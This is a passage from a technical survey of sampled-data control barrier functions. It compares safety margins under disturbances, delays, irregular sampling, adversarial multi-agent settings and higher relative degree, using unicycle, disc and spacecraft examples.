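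At T = 0.1, Method 3's margin is about 40 times smaller than Method 2's for the unicycle and about 60 times smaller for the spacecraft, and the gap widens as T shrinks. At a sampling period of one millisecond, the bound of Shaw Cortez and colleagues is within a factor of two of Method 1's for the unicycle and almost equal to it for the spacecraft, so the exponential in their bound matters mainly at long sampling periods.

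Breeden attributes most of the gap between the global margins of Methods 1 and 3 to the rate function, whose Lipschitz constant enters Method 1's margin but not Method 3's. The two tables together support this explanation for the spacecraft but not for the unicycle. With α(s) = s, that constant's contribution to ν1 equals the lowest physical margin in the table, which is 2.0 out of 2.9 for the spacecraft but only 0.54 out of 570 for the unicycle. Almost all of the unicycle's margin comes from the Lipschitz constant of b, the term that multiplies the input. Method 2 avoids most of that excess.

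Breeden and colleagues then added a second obstacle, leaving the unicycle a corridor 0.3 units wide. At full speed the vehicle covers 0.5 units in one period, more than the width of the gap. It got through with both forms of Method 3 and stopped with every other version. According to the table, the global form of Method 3 closes off about 0.013 units on each side, so most of the corridor stays open. The global forms of Methods 1 and 2 close off more than 0.5 units on each side however steep α is, so a slope steeper than the 1 used in the simulation would not have helped. Of the versions that failed, the local form of Method 2 came closest to getting through.

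These results are for ten updates a second. At a hundred updates a second, Method 2 could in principle close off as little as 0.053 units on each side, and the corridor might be passable. A corridor also puts two barrier conditions into the same quadratic program. Theorem 5 considers only one, so a designer who has checked each obstacle separately would still need to show that a single input can satisfy both conditions.

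## Disturbances, delays, several agents and other ways to close the gap

To prove the guarantee in their 2021 letter, Breeden and colleagues assume that the model is exact, that the controller reads the whole state without error, that samples come at a fixed period T, that one controller sets every input, and that the input appears in the first derivative of h. Few real machines satisfy all five assumptions. Most methods for relaxing them keep the form of the letter's conditions and increase the margin, so their main drawback is that they put more of the safe set off limits.

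### Disturbances

Wind, drag and modelling errors add an unknown term to the dynamics. In their 2023 work on turning a spacecraft, Breeden and Panagou extended Method 3 to cover any disturbance of bounded size. Let D be the most that the disturbance can add to dh/dt, and let M be the fastest rate at which the known part of dh/dt can rise. With γ = 1, the condition at each sample is

(known part of dh/dt) ≤ −h/T − D − ½TM

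The proof follows Method 3's, with D added to the bound on dh/dt.

Suppose that the point in the unit disc also drifts at up to 0.1 in an unknown direction. Then D = 0.1 and M = 1.1, and at T = 0.1 the controller margin rises from 0.05 to 0.155. The physical margin is now

δ = TD + ½T²M

which is 0.0155, about three times its value without the drift. Faster sampling also helps less than before. Without a disturbance δ shrinks with the square of T, but the new term shrinks only in proportion to T. At T = 0.01, δ is about 0.00106, which is 21 times the undisturbed value.

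Elsewhere, Breeden and Panagou recover some of this room for one of their constraints, a limit on the spacecraft's rotational energy. Most of M for this constraint came from the input, but the filter chooses the input and holds it constant, so its contribution doesn't need a worst-case bound. They moved that part out of M and into the condition as a function of u, which reduced the margin from 3.3 percent of the energy limit to 0.77 percent.

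In the undisturbed disc, the same change removes the excess altogether. The condition becomes

h(x) + T(x · u) + ½T²|u|² ≤ 0

and the left-hand side is exactly h(x + Tu), the value at the next sample. A point at rest on the rim may now stay there, whereas Method 3 made it move inwards. The price is a constraint that is quadratic in u, so the filter is no longer an ordinary quadratic program. For a later simulation in NASA's "42" spacecraft simulator, Breeden and Panagou went back to the larger margin to keep the simpler optimisation.

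### Late inputs and inexact measurements

A delay is easier to handle in a sampled system than in a continuous one, because the controller has sent only finitely many inputs that have yet to take effect. Singletary and colleagues' controller stores these inputs. If the delay is n sampling periods, it integrates the model forward through the n stored inputs to find the state at which the new input will start to act, and applies the safety condition at that state. Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2023) call this approach predictor feedback, and had already used it for measurement delays in controlling the spread of COVID-19.

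Suppose that, in the disc example, Method 3 is used with γ = 1 and the delay is one period of 0.1 seconds. A point at (0.9, 0) is moving straight outwards at full speed, and the input already sent will keep it moving that way until the next sample. A filter that used only the current position would allow another full-speed step outwards, which would start at the rim and end at radius 1.1. The predictor calculates that the point will be at (1, 0) when the new input starts, and the condition there requires it to turn inwards.

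Singletary and colleagues assume that the delay is a whole number of periods, which suits delays from computation. A controller that needs 0.045 seconds to compute a local margin can wait until the next sampling time to apply the result, which makes the delay exactly one period. But the machine runs without feedback during that period. With the drift of 0.1 from the earlier example, the predicted position can be wrong by 0.01, and the condition has to allow for this error.

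Measurement error needs the same allowance. Suppose the disc's controller measures the position only to within 0.01. To be safe, it must allow for every point within that distance of the measured position, so the largest measured radius at which it can accept a full-speed tangential command falls from 0.995 to about 0.985. Faster sampling doesn't recover that 0.01, because the measurement error doesn't depend on the sampling rate.

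For a general machine, the ball of possible states may grow as the prediction runs forward. Singletary and colleagues avoid tracking this growth by requiring incremental stability, which means that two copies of the machine given the same inputs don't move apart. Their test machine, a self-balancing Segway, lacks this property, so they add an inner feedback loop that provides it but uses some of the available input.

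Their method also includes a fallback, which the letter's method doesn't. The safe set consists of states from which a fixed backup controller, also sampled, can bring the machine to a small region known to be safe. If the filter has no solution, the backup controller takes over. But at every update the computer has to simulate the backup manoeuvre and calculate how sensitive it is to the starting state.

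In simulation, the Segway had to stay within half a metre of its starting point while a Kalman filter estimated its state from noisy sensors. The uncorrected condition kept it there at 40 updates a second but failed at 20, and it also failed with an input delay of 30 milliseconds. The corrected condition succeeded in every reported case. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2023) also addresses sampling combined with uncertainty.

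### Irregular clocks and several controllers

Small variations in the sampling period are the easiest problem to fix. Method 3's bound on h holds at every moment up to T, so an early sample does no harm, and the designer only needs to set T to the longest possible interval. If the interval in the disc example varies between 0.08 and 0.12 seconds, the designer sets T to 0.12, and δ with γ = 1 rises from 0.005 to 0.0072.

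The harder case is a group of machines that share one safety requirement, such as avoiding collisions, while each runs on its own clock. Usevitch and Panagou (2021), in *Adversarial Resilience for Sampled-Data Systems under High-Relative-Degree Safety Constraints*, treat this case and allow some members of the group to be hostile. Every machine's motion contributes to dh/dt. For each hostile machine, the condition uses the largest contribution it could make with its permitted inputs. The other machines, which Usevitch and Panagou call normal, must choose inputs that keep the total below α(−h) by a margin. In the notation used here, that margin is

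ν = (l_a + l_b·u_max + l_α + l_γ)·ε + D, with ε = (Δ/L)(e^(LT) − 1)

The first three constants are those of Method 1, summed over the normal machines. The fourth, l_γ, limits how fast the hostile machines' worst contribution can change as the state moves. D accounts for disturbances, and T is the longest interval between a machine's own samples.

Usevitch and Panagou's proof allows L to be any positive constant, so users of their result can avoid the exponential in the formula, which resembles the bound that the 2021 letter was meant to improve. As L approaches zero, ε approaches ΔT, and the margin for a single undisturbed machine becomes l1TΔ, the same as Method 1's. In March 2026, Usevitch carried a margin proportional to T over to matrix-valued barrier functions.

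Each normal machine broadcasts its input whenever it updates, and solves its own quadratic program using the latest inputs it has received from the others, so no central computer is needed. The scheme works because the machine that updated last has checked the whole sum against everyone's current inputs. This requires messages to arrive instantly and machines to update one at a time. If two machines updated at the same instant, each would rely on an input that the other was about to replace. For machines with synchronised clocks, Usevitch and Panagou use a single joint program instead.

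They simulated five unicycles, two of them hostile and chasing the nearest normal one. The sampling interval was 0.01 ± 0.002 seconds, and the normal unicycles could go twice as fast as the hostile ones. The normal unicycles stayed safe with the margin but briefly broke the safety limit without it. The run without the margin removed the allowances for both sampling and disturbances, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the violation came from sampling. In another simulation, four normal agents moving in three dimensions stayed safe among four hostile ones and ten obstacles.

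In both simulations, the quadratic program sometimes had no solution, and a normal machine then applied whichever permitted input lowered h fastest. Usevitch and Panagou prove that this is enough if, throughout a strip along the boundary, the normal machines' strongest efforts outweigh the hostile machines' by the required margin. No such result can hold for every starting position, because hostile machines can surround a normal one or pin it against a wall. The method also assumes that the normal machines know which others are hostile.

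### When the input doesn't reach the first derivative

The spacecraft's pointing constraint has relative degree two, and its barrier function has the general form

h = κ + v|v|/(2μ)

where κ ≤ 0 means that the pointing is safe, v is the rate of change of κ, and μ is the braking rate that the designer assumes is available. With this function, the letter's conditions can have no solution when v is near zero. Breeden and Panagou solve this by looking at the end of the period instead of the rate at its start. Even when v is zero, an input held for a whole period changes v, and so changes κ.

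Let ψ be the part of dv/dt that the controller knows at the sample, which is linear in the input. Let D now bound what the disturbance can add to dv/dt, and let J bound how fast ψ can rise. After one period, κ is at most

p = κ + vT + ½T²(ψ + D) + JT³/6

and v is at most w = v + T(ψ + D) + ½JT². The largest possible h is therefore p + w|w|/(2μ). The filter requires p ≤ −δ and p + w|w|/(2μ) ≤ −Δ, where δ and Δ are small positive margins (Δ is no longer a speed here). Both requirements amount to upper limits on ψ, so the filter is still a quadratic program.

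The margins are necessary because κ can rise and fall again between two safe samples. Breeden and Panagou show that where h and κ peak together, d²κ/dt² is never below −μ. One of the two samples is at most T/2 away from the peak, so without disturbances or changes in ψ, the peak can be at most μT²/8 higher than κ at that sample. For their spacecraft, with five updates a second, this is 0.0000084. Including the disturbance and the change in ψ raises it to 0.000011, or about 2.3 seconds of arc. Bounding the second derivative of h directly, as Method 3 does, would have given a margin more than 200 times as large as the method needs. (A peak of h can also come before the peak of κ, and a separate bound of similar size covers that case.)

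Most of the added conservatism comes from a smaller μ. With continuous updates, the designer could assume a braking rate of 0.0025, but with sampling only 0.00167, so the spacecraft needs about 50% more room to stop. With the smaller μ, a permitted input exists at every state in the tightened safe set, at least for one constraint at a time. If the sampling period is too long or the disturbance too strong, no suitable μ exists, and the designer learns this before running the machine.

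Breeden and Panagou tested the filter on a simulated small satellite that had to keep two instruments at least 45 degrees from the Sun. With the filter, the satellite settled on its target in 207 seconds. A nonlinear predictive controller took 804 seconds and briefly broke a pointing limit, and two controllers based on Lyapunov functions took 339 and 1,720 seconds. These times depend on tuning, and the 339-second controller could have been faster at the risk of breaking the rate limit. The filter's longest computation took 0.021 seconds, about a tenth of the sampling period. When Breeden and Panagou widened the forbidden cone to about 54 degrees, the satellite stopped at its edge, safe but short of the target. With a different main controller under the same filter, it reached the target in 374 seconds.

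Usevitch and Panagou handle any relative degree differently. They build a chain of functions until the input appears. Each function is the rate of change of the previous one plus a rate function applied to the previous one. They then apply their margin to the last function in the chain. All the machines' inputs have to appear at the same step, which rules out a group in which some machines control their velocity and others their acceleration.

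Liu, Xiao and Belta remark that earlier sampled-data work mainly covers relative degree one. That is fair, but these two Michigan papers had covered higher relative degrees by 2023. Liu and colleagues replace the chain's Method 1 margin with one like Method 3's, and add a way to meet deadlines. Their corrected filter could still have no solution, a difficulty that Breeden and Panagou's more specialised construction removes for a single constraint.

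Even with relative degree one, there can be states where dh/dt does not depend on the input. Brunke and colleagues studied sampled filters at such states. The uncorrected condition places no limit on the input there, so the filter is inactive for the whole sampling period, and the machine can leave the safe set or switch rapidly between inputs. Their remedies either add a penalty to the filter's objective or change the barrier function so that the machine avoids these states. They tested these remedies in simulation and on a real quadrotor.

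The centre of the disc is such a state. If the point's top speed were 15 instead of 1, a full-speed command would satisfy the uncorrected condition but take the point to radius 1.5 within one period of 0.1 seconds. Method 3 would have no solution there, as happened earlier when the sampling period was too long. The quadratic condition from the section on disturbances correctly allows any speed up to 10.

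### Checking a predicted state instead of a derivative

Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022), in *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, object to any use of margins, because margins depend on constants that are hard to estimate, and overestimating them makes the controller more conservative. Sampling faster is the usual way to reduce this conservatism, but it may be impractical and can excite vibrations that the model omits. This criticism applies most to the exponential bound and Method 1, and much less to Method 3.

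Their alternative is to predict the next sampled state and test h there. An exact prediction is rarely available, so they use Runge–Kutta formulas, the standard family for solving differential equations numerically. If F(x, u) is the predicted state, the condition is

h(F(x, u)) − h(x) ≤ Tα(−h(x))

A predicted state can also depend on an input that does not appear in dh/dt. For example, a spacecraft's thrust affects its position at the next sample. The condition on the predicted state is generally nonlinear in u. Taylor and colleagues choose barrier functions and formulas that keep it convex, so a fast solver can still handle it. Robust zero-order barrier functions, a 2025 method for ship-mounted cranes, also use predicted states instead of derivatives.

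The guarantee, which Taylor and colleagues call practical safety, is weaker than forward invariance. For any distance R, however small, there is a sampling period below which the state at every sample stays within R of the safe set. The prediction error in one step becomes negligible relative to the sampling period T as T shrinks, whereas outside the safe set the condition forces h to decrease by an amount proportional to T. When T is short enough, this decrease exceeds the error, so the state can't drift further out. The theorem shows that such a period exists but doesn't give its length.

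It also doesn't cover the time between samples. Taylor and colleagues argue that violations there can be too small to matter, or even to detect, when sampling is fast. If a point passes a circular obstacle of radius 1 at speed 1 with T = 0.1, a straight step between two points on the edge cuts at most 0.00125 into the obstacle, and halving T divides that depth by four. But at speed 30 the point crosses the whole obstacle in one period, as in the earlier example, and every sample is still safe. The argument therefore holds only if the distance the machine covers in one period is small compared with the obstacle. A designer who relies on it has to check this separately, using the same kind of speed bound that the margins require.
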